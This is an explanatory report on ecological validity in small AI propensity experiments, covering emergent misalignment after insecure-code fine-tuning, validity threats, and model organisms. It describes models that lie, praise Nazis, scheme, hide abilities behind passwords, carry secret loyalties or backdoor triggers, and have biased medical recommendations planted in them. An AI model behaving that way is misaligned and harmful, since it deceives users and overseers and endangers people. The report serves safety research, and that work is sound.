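# Ecological validity in early tests of AI models' propensities

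## Propensities, capabilities and what ecological validity means

Ecological validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which the conditions of an experiment resemble the real conditions its conclusion is about. It matters in AI safety because researchers want to know what AI models will tend to do before the models are capable enough for those tendencies to be dangerous, and most of the evidence so far comes from small experiments. In these experiments, a researcher trains an existing language model a little further on a few thousand flawed examples and records how its behaviour changes. Future models will be more capable, and developers will train them on far more data and in several stages. Whether a small experiment's result holds for such a model depends on which of these differences affect the behaviour being tested.

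### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is something a model can do when it is trying, and a propensity is what it tends to do when it could do several things. For example, a chat model has the capability to write a vicious insult, and usually will for anyone who needs lines for the villain in a play. But when the same model answers customers about late parcels, it almost never insults them, even the rude ones, so it has a propensity to stay polite. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a collection of test items and scoring rubrics, makes the same distinction and lists the European Union's code of practice for AI among the documents that recommend looking at propensities.

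The two also behave differently as quantities. More capability should never make a model worse at a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into a formula. They start from a standard model in educational testing, where a test taker of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

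P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it climbs. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The resulting curve is hill-shaped, with success likely while the propensity θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The constant A scales the peak to 1. For example, a model might be offered a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average. A reckless model chooses the $500 gamble and an overcautious one takes the $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. If u goes to infinity, no level of the propensity is too high, and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

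The team wrote questions easy enough that a wrong answer would suggest a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks then predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers had deliberately induced the tendencies, which were mild, such as risk aversion or a preference for red over blue. The results therefore show that propensities can be measured, but they are weaker evidence about tendencies that training produces by accident.

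Serious harm generally requires both a bad propensity and the capability to act on it, so it makes sense to test for bad propensities before models can do much with them. If a model is inclined to sabotage its users' work but too clumsy to hide it, the developer can find and correct the fault. In a much more capable model, the same inclination could go unnoticed until many companies were using the model, and it would then be far harder to correct. The drawback of testing early is that researchers have to test a different model from the one they are worried about.

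### How developers train a current model

Most developers publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of language models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Its pipeline therefore makes a good worked example.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, largely from crawled sources and including a large set of scientific papers. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages, describes this state as "knowledge without behavior".

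Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on selected documents. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the team deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical size at 100 to 500 billion tokens. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), frontier models now include this stage, but little has been published about how developers build it. In that study, midtraining one model on 500 billion tokens raised its score on a test of repairing real software from 60.7 to 64.5, with the same later training in both cases. After midtraining, Olmo 3 had a shorter training run on long documents, which lets it handle inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens.

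Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model sees requests paired with example responses and learns to reproduce the responses. This teaches it to respond as an assistant, answering the question, keeping to a format and calling tools with the right syntax. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the examples included long synthetic reasoning traces. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same request and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. It mainly adjusts taste, as *What Broke & Why* calls it, although the Olmo team also found that it extended the model's reasoning beyond what SFT had achieved.

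In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning from example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Olmo 3's tasks covered mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. *What Broke & Why* points out that RL can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, so its results depend on the earlier training stages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes an example from the OctoThinker project, in which the same RL recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen, whose midtraining was rich in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama, whose midtraining was not.

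The order is not fixed either, and developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains two separate experts, one for long practical tasks and one for alignment. Each goes through a short SFT phase followed by RL. The pipeline then combines them by distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of its teachers. Researchers who want an experiment to resemble "real training" therefore have to specify which developer's training they mean.

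The main training run for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, with about 47 days for the base model and nine for post-training. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, for a model that is small by commercial standards.

### A small experiment: emergent misalignment

In a typical propensity experiment, the researcher takes a fully trained model, fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples of one specific kind, and asks it a set of test questions before and after the fine-tuning.

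To save memory, most researchers do not retrain the whole model. They train a low-rank adapter. A language model stores what it has learned in large matrices of numbers, its weights. The adapter leaves each matrix W as it is and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W′ = W + s · BA.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. At rank 32, B is 4,096 by 32 and A is 32 by 4,096, so training adjusts only about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and a setting called alpha controls its strength, s.

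Jan Betley and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes their training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer containing a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on this data, then asked it unrelated questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. None of this was in the training data. Betley's team gave the name "emergent misalignment" to broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow flaw.

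How often the effect appeared depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rate as 20% on eight questions, which Betley's team had picked out afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The 6% figure is the better guide to how the model behaves in general, though the 20% figure is still useful for showing that the effect exists.

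Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so extra training on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes did not become misaligned either, at least on the original test. Dubiński's team later did find misalignment with this kind of training when they put cues from the training data into the questions. The flawed code alone therefore does not explain the original result. It seems to matter whether the assistant in the training examples is hiding a vulnerability from someone who trusts it.

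Other groups have reproduced the effect in some models but not in many others. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced it in GPT-4o, as did Schreiber and Goldstein, who measured a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 open models with rank-32 adapters, as in the original study, and found a consistent effect in only two. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that insecure-code training lowered alignment on the original eight questions in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family.

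It is also very different from the pipeline that produced Olmo 3. Schreiber and Goldstein's version trained the adapter on 5,400 examples in 43 updates, with no other data mixed in and no further training afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues call their own, closely related setup "small-scale and artificial". Nobody disputes this, but it is hard to say what follows from it, and psychologists have been arguing about the same problem for decades.

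### Ecological validity, then and now

Egon Brunswik, an Austrian psychologist who moved to Berkeley, introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s. He studied how people use observable cues to judge things they cannot observe directly. A cue's ecological validity was its correlation with the hidden property across the situations a person meets, and had nothing to do with whether an experiment was realistic. Hammond (1978), in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, gives the example of judging somebody's intelligence from the height of their forehead or the size of their vocabulary. Vocabulary size presumably predicts intelligence better, and so has the higher ecological validity.

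Brunswik had a separate term, representative design, for the problem of carrying results out of the laboratory. Psychologists sampled their subjects carefully but not the situations they put them in. Kenneth Hammond, who spent decades defending Brunswik's ideas, cites a 1977 study that had a decent sample of raters, 118, but only one person for them to rate. Hammond's *Representative Design* (1998) states that results generalise only to the circumstances the researcher has sampled. Test questions for a language model are also a sample of circumstances. In the insecure-code experiment, the rate of misalignment fell by more than two-thirds when the same model was asked 48 questions fixed in advance instead of eight hand-picked ones.

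According to Hammond, prominent psychologists began in about 1974 to use "ecological validity" to mean how closely an experiment resembles everyday life, or whether its results hold there. Hammond objected that this merged two ideas Brunswik had kept separate and emptied a precise term of its meaning. The later essay adds a more practical objection, that "real world" doesn't describe anything, so praising an experiment for resembling it doesn't show which conditions the result applies to.

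People argued about ecological validity before the term existed. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes a dispute that began in 1899, when a critic named Mills complained that the cats Edward Thorndike shut in puzzle boxes could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming anything concretely unfit about them. Holleman and colleagues side with Hammond and want researchers to specify the context they are interested in instead of appealing to the "real world".

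The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science fairly replies that ideas change as people use them, and that this is not a fault in itself. It adopts the later definition, but warns against using the term as a "checkbox" for one's own work or a "cudgel" against other people's. The later meaning has also reached AI research. Malaviya (2025), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Evaluations of Language Models*, cites Brunswik for the aim that test results should generalise to real-world contexts, which is the same shift Hammond complained of.

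Hammond seems right about the history, but the older usage probably can't be revived. From here on, this report uses the term in its later sense, resemblance to the real conditions, and follows Hammond in requiring that one say what those conditions are. For an early test of propensities, the real conditions are a more capable model, a developer's full training pipeline, and ordinary use, where the model has no reason to suspect a test.

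No experiment will match all of that, but resemblance matters only where a difference would change the result. Hammond's essay uses the same criterion, defining the important variables as those that, if ignored, "would produce a critically different result". Experiments are needed to identify these variables, which can vary from one kind of training to another. Wang and colleagues repeated their work on versions of OpenAI's models that had never had safety training, a large departure from anything a developer would normally release. When they used supervised fine-tuning on bad answers, the lack of safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became. When they used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one.

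## What a small experiment can be evidence for

OpenAI's results with GPT-4o and o3-mini suggest that an effect found under one set of training conditions may not hold under another, so it helps to state precisely which conditions a result applies to. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this. It addresses language model research in general, where the largest training runs cost so much that even a developer may do each one only once.

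### The effect of a change in training

A training recipe, written ψ, is everything a developer controls in making a model, including the architecture, the data, the settings and the random seed. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe. An outcome, y, is any property of the finished model that somebody cares about, such as the percentage of its answers that are misaligned. The effect of the treatment is then

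τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change and y(∅) is the outcome without it. E is an average, which is needed because some randomness remains even when the recipe is fixed. The "| ψ" means that the rest of the recipe is the same in both cases. In the insecure-code experiment, ψ is whatever OpenAI did to make GPT-4o, a is the added fine-tuning on 6,000 flawed answers, and y is the rate of misaligned answers to the test questions. If that rate went from 0 to 20%, τ would be 20 percentage points.

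Because ψ is part of the formula, the effect of insecure code is defined only for a particular outcome and the particular recipe it is added to.

König and colleagues then take four kinds of validity from the social sciences. The first, statistical validity, concerns whether an estimate is reliable. If a model gives one misaligned answer in 100 before fine-tuning and three in 100 afterwards, the difference may be due to chance. Asking more questions would help, but it would not show whether a second fine-tuning run with another random seed would produce the same result.

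Internal validity means that the treatment caused the observed difference. Controlled experiments usually have it, because the researcher changes only the treatment. It is much harder to establish by comparing published models. For example, models with newer architectures tend to score higher on benchmarks, but developers also changed their training data over the same years.

External validity means that the effect carries over to another recipe. If ψ′ is the recipe in the experiment and ψ is the one of interest, it requires that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′). Construct validity means that the treatment and outcome in the experiment represent those in the research question. Researchers might want to know what happens when flawed code gets into pretraining data, but fine-tune a finished model on flawed code instead. Their result could be correct for fine-tuning without answering the question about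 pretraining.

Ecological validity involves both external and construct validity. An unrealistic model threatens an experiment's external validity, while unrealistic training and testing threaten its construct validity. König and colleagues admit that the border can be blurry. They treat a substitution as a matter of external validity if it asks the same causal question about a different recipe, and as a matter of construct validity if it changes the question.

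### Three substitutions

Researchers who lack the resources for the ideal experiment replace some part of it with a proxy that requires fewer. A proxy model (ψ′) is usually a smaller model trained on a scaled-down version of the same recipe. Using one threatens external validity, but proxy models have worked very well for predicting how accurately a model will predict text after pretraining. DeepSeek LLM, for example, reports forecasting the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. However, these forecasts tend to fail when the mix of pretraining data changes, and some behaviours appear only above a certain scale. Experiments on small models alone cannot reveal such a failure, so someone eventually has to train a large model and check.

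Proxy treatments and proxy outcomes both threaten construct validity. A proxy treatment (a′) replaces the change in training. Most often, researchers fine-tune a finished model instead of retraining it from the start. A proxy outcome (y′) replaces the measurement. For instance, some researchers estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of the questions, but König and colleagues cite evidence that these estimates fail for the most capable models.

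A typical propensity experiment makes all three substitutions: a current model for a future one, a short fine-tuning run for a full pipeline, and chat questions for real work. The resulting threats to validity accumulate. A few papers list their own substitutions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which studies methods for correcting ten kinds of misbehaviour, describes its evaluations as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. It adds that nobody tested whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In the notation above, the study uses y′ in place of y and ψ′ in place of ψ.

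The framework covers only the errors that a substitution introduces. It takes the original treatment and outcome as given, and this limit matters for propensities. If the rate of alarming answers to a set of chat questions is a poor measure of misalignment, repeating the experiment on a frontier model with an unlimited budget would not make it a good one.

### When fine-tuning stands in for pretraining

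König and colleagues' main example of a misleading proxy treatment comes from privacy research. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

The ideal way to measure how much a model reveals about its pretraining data is to pretrain it with and without certain texts. That is expensive, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the texts for several passes and then attack the fine-tuned model. König and colleagues argue that this overstates the leakage, because pretraining generally uses each text about once and the model soon forgets most of what it learned early on.

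*CheckMIABench* (2026) tested existing attacks on pretraining data from the Pythia family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and reports that none scored significantly above 0.5. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that a stronger attack, which compares the target with many specially trained reference models and needs much more computation, stayed below 0.7 on models trained for a single pass. *SOFT* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that most attacks on a pretrained Pythia model did little better than guessing, but that some reached about 0.9 after three passes of fine-tuning.

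Repetition is only part of the reason, since Zhang's team also found significant leakage after a single pass of fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning datasets are far smaller, so each text has more influence. When a text appears in training also matters. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments inside one pretraining run of 210 billion tokens, and texts they had marked late in the run were easier to detect than those marked early. They also added benchmark questions and answers to the data. Four repetitions inflated the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions inflated it by 19.

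The fine-tuning studies are sound evidence about fine-tuning, and a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on patient records needs their numbers. People are misled only when they apply those numbers to pretraining, and they may then give up some of a model's performance to prevent a leak that would hardly have occurred.

The privacy results do not establish that small experiments overstate bad propensities in the same way, because membership inference detects a trace of one specific text, whereas a propensity is a general pattern that many different examples can reinforce. The insecure-code examples were also a small dataset that the model saw last, with nothing else mixed in, which seems a good reason to suspect an overestimate. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted backdoors in the same pretraining run, using about 0.1% of the tokens, spread evenly through the data. At the end of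 the run, a trigger phrase still made the model leak significantly more of its prompt, so some effects of a small amount of bad data do survive pretraining.

### How the gap adds up

Suppose a small study fine-tunes a model on flawed data and finds that misaligned answers rise by 19 percentage points. A developer wants to know what the same data would do in its own pipeline. The numbers in this example are invented.

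The developer undoes the substitutions one at a time. It first mixes the flawed examples into its ordinary fine-tuning data instead of training on them separately at the end, and the effect falls from 19 points to 8. It then adds the reinforcement learning that the small study left out, which brings the effect down to 5. Finally it replaces the chat questions with an agentic test, in which the model carries out long tasks with tools, and the effect falls to 2. The total gap is the sum of the steps:

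19 − 2 = (19 − 8) + (8 − 5) + (5 − 2) = 11 + 3 + 3 = 17.

In the notation of König and colleagues, the same sum is

τ(a′, y′; ψ′) − τ(a, y; ψ)
= [τ(a′, y′; ψ′) − τ(a, y′; ψ′)]
+ [τ(a, y′; ψ′) − τ(a, y′; ψ)]
+ [τ(a, y′; ψ) − τ(a, y; ψ)].

The middle terms cancel, so this holds for any numbers. Each pair of brackets contains one substitution and equals zero if that substitution is harmless. The three lines are the errors from the proxy treatment, the proxy recipe and the proxy outcome.

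The sizes of the steps depend on the order, however. A second team might start with the test, because changing it requires no new training:

| Order | Start | After 1st change | After 2nd change | After 3rd change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix data, add RL, change test | 19 | 8 (−11) | 5 (−3) | 2 (−3) |
| Change test, add RL, mix data | 19 | 9 (−10) | 4 (−5) | 2 (−2) |

Both teams start at 19 and finish at 2. But mixing the data accounts for 11 points of the drop in one order and 2 in the other, while the test accounts for 3 and 10, respectively.

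Some of this is simple arithmetic. If each change halved the remaining effect, the first would remove 9.5 points, the second 4.75 and the third about 2.4, whatever order the changes came in. Reporting each step as a proportion of the effect remaining before it would correct for this. A real interaction is harder to correct for. Reinforcement learning on agentic tasks might remove the bad behaviour from agentic work but not from conversation, and then the measured effect of the RL step would depend on which test the team was using at the time.

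A statement such as "most of the gap comes from the unrealistic test" is incomplete without a description of the other conditions. The second team could correctly report that the test explains 10 of the 17 points, while a team that had already fixed the training would report 3. The steps can also have opposite effects. If mixing the data removed 11 points and reinforcement learning added 11, the small study's result would match the pipeline's by luck, and the next change to the pipeline might end the match.

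Three substitutions give eight combinations, and testing all of them would show the size of each step in every order. The combinations closest to real training also take the most compute, which is why people use proxies. Researchers can sometimes check for interactions with less compute. Bordt and Pawelczyk did so by applying their changes to a partly trained model, and found the interactions among their ten experiments negligible. But those experiments covered largely unrelated things, such as invented facts, arithmetic problems and watermarks. The data mix, the RL stage and the test in the example all bear on the same behaviour, so there is more reason to expect them to interact.

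### Model organisms and the claims they support

Many small experiments do not try to estimate what a developer's pipeline would do. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues proposed building "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it under controlled conditions. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) notes that they borrowed the idea from biology. In *Three types of model organism* (2026), Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by purpose, which is useful because each purpose requires a different kind of realism.

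A worst-case organism makes a problem as hard as possible in order to test a safety technique. For example, researchers use password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, to test methods for uncovering hidden abilities. They use sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger appears, to test whether safety training can remove bad behaviour. If a technique works on a worst-case organism, it should also work on real models, which ought to be easier, so the organism does not have to resemble anything a developer would produce.

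The test case does have to be harder than the real one, which is not guaranteed. One reader of Ward's post complained that merely hoping for this is a bad attitude in security work, and Ward agreed that the method requires a good reason to believe the test case is harder. There is reason to doubt it, because narrow fine-tuning can leave traces in a model that make the planted trait unrealistically easy to find, as Wang, Bau and Wallace note in *How to train your model organism* (2026). An auditing method that succeeds on such a model may be detecting the traces, and could fail on a model that acquired the trait another way.

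A natural organism comes from a change that might plausibly occur in real training. Ward gives emergent misalignment as one example. Another is rewarding a model for written reasoning that looks good to a monitor, then checking whether the monitor can still catch bad behaviour. These experiments support the claim that ordinary training could plausibly lead to a failure, so the training change they test must be realistic. Companies do fine-tune finished models on their own narrow data, and the insecure-code experiment closely matches that practice. It is a much weaker guide to what the same examples would do inside a developer's main pipeline.

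A constructed organism is an attempt to build the feared system directly, in order to get an early look at it. Apollo Research, for example, trained a model on a written specification for scheming, which no developer would do in earnest. Others have trained models on false facts to see how a system that really held those beliefs would behave. The training can be as artificial as researchers like, but the resulting model must behave as the real system would. Several readers could not see how this differed from the worst-case type, since researchers train directly for the trait in both cases. The answer in the discussion was that a worst-case organism only has to be difficult, while a constructed one only has to be realistic.

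Another reader proposed adding "knockouts", models missing one part of their training, named after the mice from which geneticists have removed a single gene. Examples include models trained to be helpful but never to refuse harmful requests, and models whose only post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Ward would count these as natural organisms, because they too help explain what training pipelines do. In König's notation, the treatment is the removal of a stage. OpenAI's versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini without safety training were knockouts. The order problem from the worked example applies here too, because removing safety training from a complete pipeline may not simply reverse the effect of adding it to a model that has had nothing else.

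### Which claims need realism

One case is enough to prove that something can happen. Before the insecure-code experiment, it was reasonable to assume that training a model on a narrow flaw would produce only a narrow flaw. A single model that praised Nazis after fine-tuning on insecure Python code refuted that as a general rule, and the artificial setup does not weaken the refutation. The setup does limit the claim to what can happen after this kind of fine-tuning.

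A claim about how often something will happen needs far more, because the treatment effect itself must carry over. In the invented example it did not, falling from 19 points to 2. Comparisons fall in between. A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know only which is worse, and that ranking might hold even if both effects shrink. But it might not, since König and colleagues cite work in which the conclusion about which training data was better no longer held once other training settings changed.

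The hardest claim to support is that a failure will not happen. If a small experiment finds no bad behaviour, the model may have been too weak, the dose too low or the questions badly chosen. As a reader of Ward's post pointed out, model organisms can demonstrate that a failure mode exists but can never prove that it doesn't.

Some claims do depend on resemblance, and work on model organisms in biology suggests that the resemblance to look for is in mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes one account in which results carry over between species because the species share ancestry and biological mechanisms. Looking alike is neither necessary nor sufficient. Laboratories once used frogs as pregnancy tests, which worked because frogs respond to the same hormones as humans despite looking so different. In psychiatric research, by contrast, scientists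 often select animals for single symptoms, such as poor working memory, without knowing whether the cause is the same as in a patient. Shared ancestry is only a rough guide to shared mechanism. Arcadia Science (2025) found that evolutionary distance does not always determine how useful a species is as a model for a particular human gene.

An AI model that researchers have trained to scheme is much like the forgetful mouse. It has the symptom because they selected for it, but the cause may be quite different from whatever would make a future model scheme. Ward suggests building such models in several independent ways and looking for behaviour they have in common, which is less likely to be an accident of one method. This is good advice, but it works only if the methods are really independent. If all of them fine-tune a finished model on a small dataset, they depart from real training in the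 same way, and the models may behave alike for that reason.

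## Side effects of fine-tuning on narrow data

Most model organisms and most experiments on emergent misalignment rely on narrow fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on one kind of data. If narrow data changes a model in ways that a developer's more varied data would not, an experiment can produce behaviour that comes from the method and has little to do with the trait under study.

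### How narrow data can distort a model

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts its training examples. When every example is a Python program, the loss does not penalise changes in how the model talks about history or money. In broad training, examples of ordinary conversation would penalise those changes and push the model back. The insecure programs in the original emergent misalignment experiment did not teach GPT-4o to praise Nazis, but training on them did not penalise it for doing so.

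This explains how bad behaviour can spread but not why it does, since the model could have learned to write insecure code without changing in any other way. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow behaviour alone, but that the general solution, giving harmful answers everywhere, is measurably more stable and efficient. The paper also mentions a survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment, so intuition is a poor guide to behaviour that the training data doesn't determine.

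Narrow data can also make its subject too prominent in a model. A researcher discovered this by accident while training models to believe false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a model trains on invented articles and reports that treat a false fact as true. The models learned the facts but also mentioned them in loosely related conversations. The models were meant as test cases for auditing, the search for hidden traits in a model, and these mentions made them too easy. Two colleagues then decoded the models' internal computations into words and found that the false fact was, in effect, always active, even before anyone had asked about it. Models trained on a mixture of the invented documents and ordinary text still believed the false fact, but it seemed less prominent in them.

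Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a fact unusually prominent to a model, which matters for any experiment that implants a fact and then checks whether the model acts on it. One researcher who has run such experiments thinks the prominence may be partly fair, because a more capable model will easily recall the relevant facts anyway. However, the experimenters choose which fact to make prominent, and a different fact, made equally prominent, might have led the model to behave differently.

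Finally, a change of context or a little further training may remove what a model learns from narrow data, though the evidence for this is thin. A researcher who worked on password-locked models compared training a toy model from scratch with fine-tuning it, and found that the fine-tuned behaviour was more fragile. Their best guess was that recovering a hidden ability takes 2 to 10 times as many examples as the published experiments suggested, but they thought the toy task was too simple for much confidence.

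These side effects bias an experiment in different directions. Unconstrained behaviour and excessive prominence would tend to make a small experiment overstate how often a bad propensity appears. Fragility would make the propensity look easier to remove than it would be in a model that acquired it during ordinary training.

### Reading the training data from the model's activations

The observation about false facts led to a systematic study, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). It covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty were trained on false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, and the others were trained to express a love of cats or to avoid revealing a secret word.

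As a model reads, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. The team ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same 10,000 texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They then took the average difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)).

Here hⱼ stands for the activations at token j. The average difference δ was easy to interpret even on unrelated text, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed the model beyond the subject it was trained on. When the team decoded δ into words for a model trained on false claims about baking, "culinary" was among the top results. Adding a multiple of δ to the activations while a model was writing also made the model bring up the subject. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice was asked for a joke about a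 barista and a quantum physicist and started recommending high-growth stocks.

To measure how much this reveals, the team asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each organism had been fine-tuned on. With the decoded differences and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of organisms. With the differences alone, it identified the objective for 82%. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

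Minder's team suspected overfitting. Because all the training documents share a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, whatever it is reading. The team tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with those of the original model. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested, as expected if the constant signal had been helping. It improved predictions of ordinary text in two of the models, so the signal had been making those predictions worse. The result for the third model was unclear because any such replacement disrupted it.

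Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding a tenth as many ordinary ones made a significant difference, and with equal numbers the agents could no longer reliably identify the objective. In the smallest Llama model, the trace dropped to its normal level at a ratio of ten to one, but the fine-tuning also instilled the false facts less firmly. The other two models showed a much milder version of this trade-off.

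The most relevant comparison for early propensity tests is with broader training. Fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, while fine-tuning on a moderately specialised field left a weaker trace that was partly detectable. This supports the worry that tools which read activations seem to work better on model organisms than they would on ordinary models. The study shows this only for internal traces and did not test whether mixing makes the organisms' outward behaviour more realistic.

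### Are public model organisms "fried"?

*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026 by Arcadia Alignment (not the biology company Arcadia Science), claims that the fine-tuning harms models' behaviour as well as leaving a trace in their activations. The problem may therefore matter even to someone who only wants to observe behaviour. Arcadia Alignment tested three public collections: models with strong characters, such as a poetic or a loving one; AuditBench, whose models have concealed traits, such as a secret loyalty; and emergently misaligned models.

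Almost every model organism had less coherent preferences than the model it was fine-tuned from. Most kept their scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but became considerably worse at following precise instructions and predicting ordinary web text. None stayed close to its original model on the full set of tests, and a researcher who tested only general knowledge would have missed most of these changes.

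The team found two further problems when it read the outputs. Some organisms built on reasoning models no longer reasoned properly. An AuditBench model trained to defer to users produced a correctly formed reasoning section 56% of the time, compared with 100% before that training, and sometimes filled the section with junk tokens. Other organisms recited their training data. Several AuditBench models had trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Given only the words "Imagine a world", one of them wrote about PRISM-4's opaque responses. Of 18,584 completions from this group of models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. The team examined 300 of these and judged 41% to be complete non sequiturs. About half of those non sequiturs also described the model's supposedly hidden trait as if it were a documented fact.

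Replies to the post disputed much of this. One of AuditBench's developers explained that the team had deliberately trained the models without reasoning, because it is harder to make a model keep a secret while it reasons. The team had written a new conversation format with no reasoning section, which probably explains the broken traces, and their main results came from Llama models. Another commenter had also found that training a reasoning model on answers alone can badly damage its reasoning, though the damage varied from run to run.

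Another critic argued that many of the losses follow from the traits themselves. A model trained to be poetic or funny should be expected to follow precise instructions less well, and a model pushed hard towards goodness should be expected to refuse a little more often. The critic also objected that predicting web text is a poor test for any chat model, and that the drops in general knowledge were mostly small. The remaining problem, in the critic's view, was that the traits were too prominent for models meant to challenge auditors.

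The critic seems right that "fried" is too strong a word for the collection as a whole, and a developer's choice to train without reasoning is weak evidence about model organisms in general. The leaks are harder to dismiss. Secret disloyalty doesn't explain why a model would recite documents about PRISM-4, and a group of independent researchers replied that they had found similar leakage in many public model organisms outside AuditBench. They collect many completions and rank them by how much more likely each one is under the model organism than under a trusted reference model. An auditing agent that could see the top-ranked completions detected the hidden trait in AuditBench models 73% of the time on average. The researchers worry that a future deceptive model would not leak like this.

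Arcadia Alignment counts a model organism's behaviour as realistic if the finished model could still pass for one a company would release. This is fairly easy to check with standard tests, but it is much harder to check whether the trait could have emerged in a plausible development pipeline.

### Building a less damaged organism

Wang, Bau and Wallace address the concern about behaviour by measuring whether an organism meets three requirements. It must show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise. It must keep the original model's general abilities. Its outputs and activations must also look natural, meaning that on unrelated questions they do not reveal that the model is an organism. To test whether its reasoning looks natural, a judge model reads solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses whether the organism or the original model wrote them. An accuracy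 of 50%, the same as guessing at random, counts as perfectly natural.

The team tried this on a new set of medical organisms, each built by planting a bias in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The three biases were recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, recommending low doses for Asian patients, and diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women. The team trained many versions of each organism, some by SFT and some by DPO, and compared only those that showed the bias reliably. In the table, 1 means as good as the original model, and the overall score averages five measures of ability and naturalness.

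| Planted bias | Medical accuracy, SFT | Medical accuracy, DPO | Overall, SFT | Overall, DPO | Overall, DPO with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
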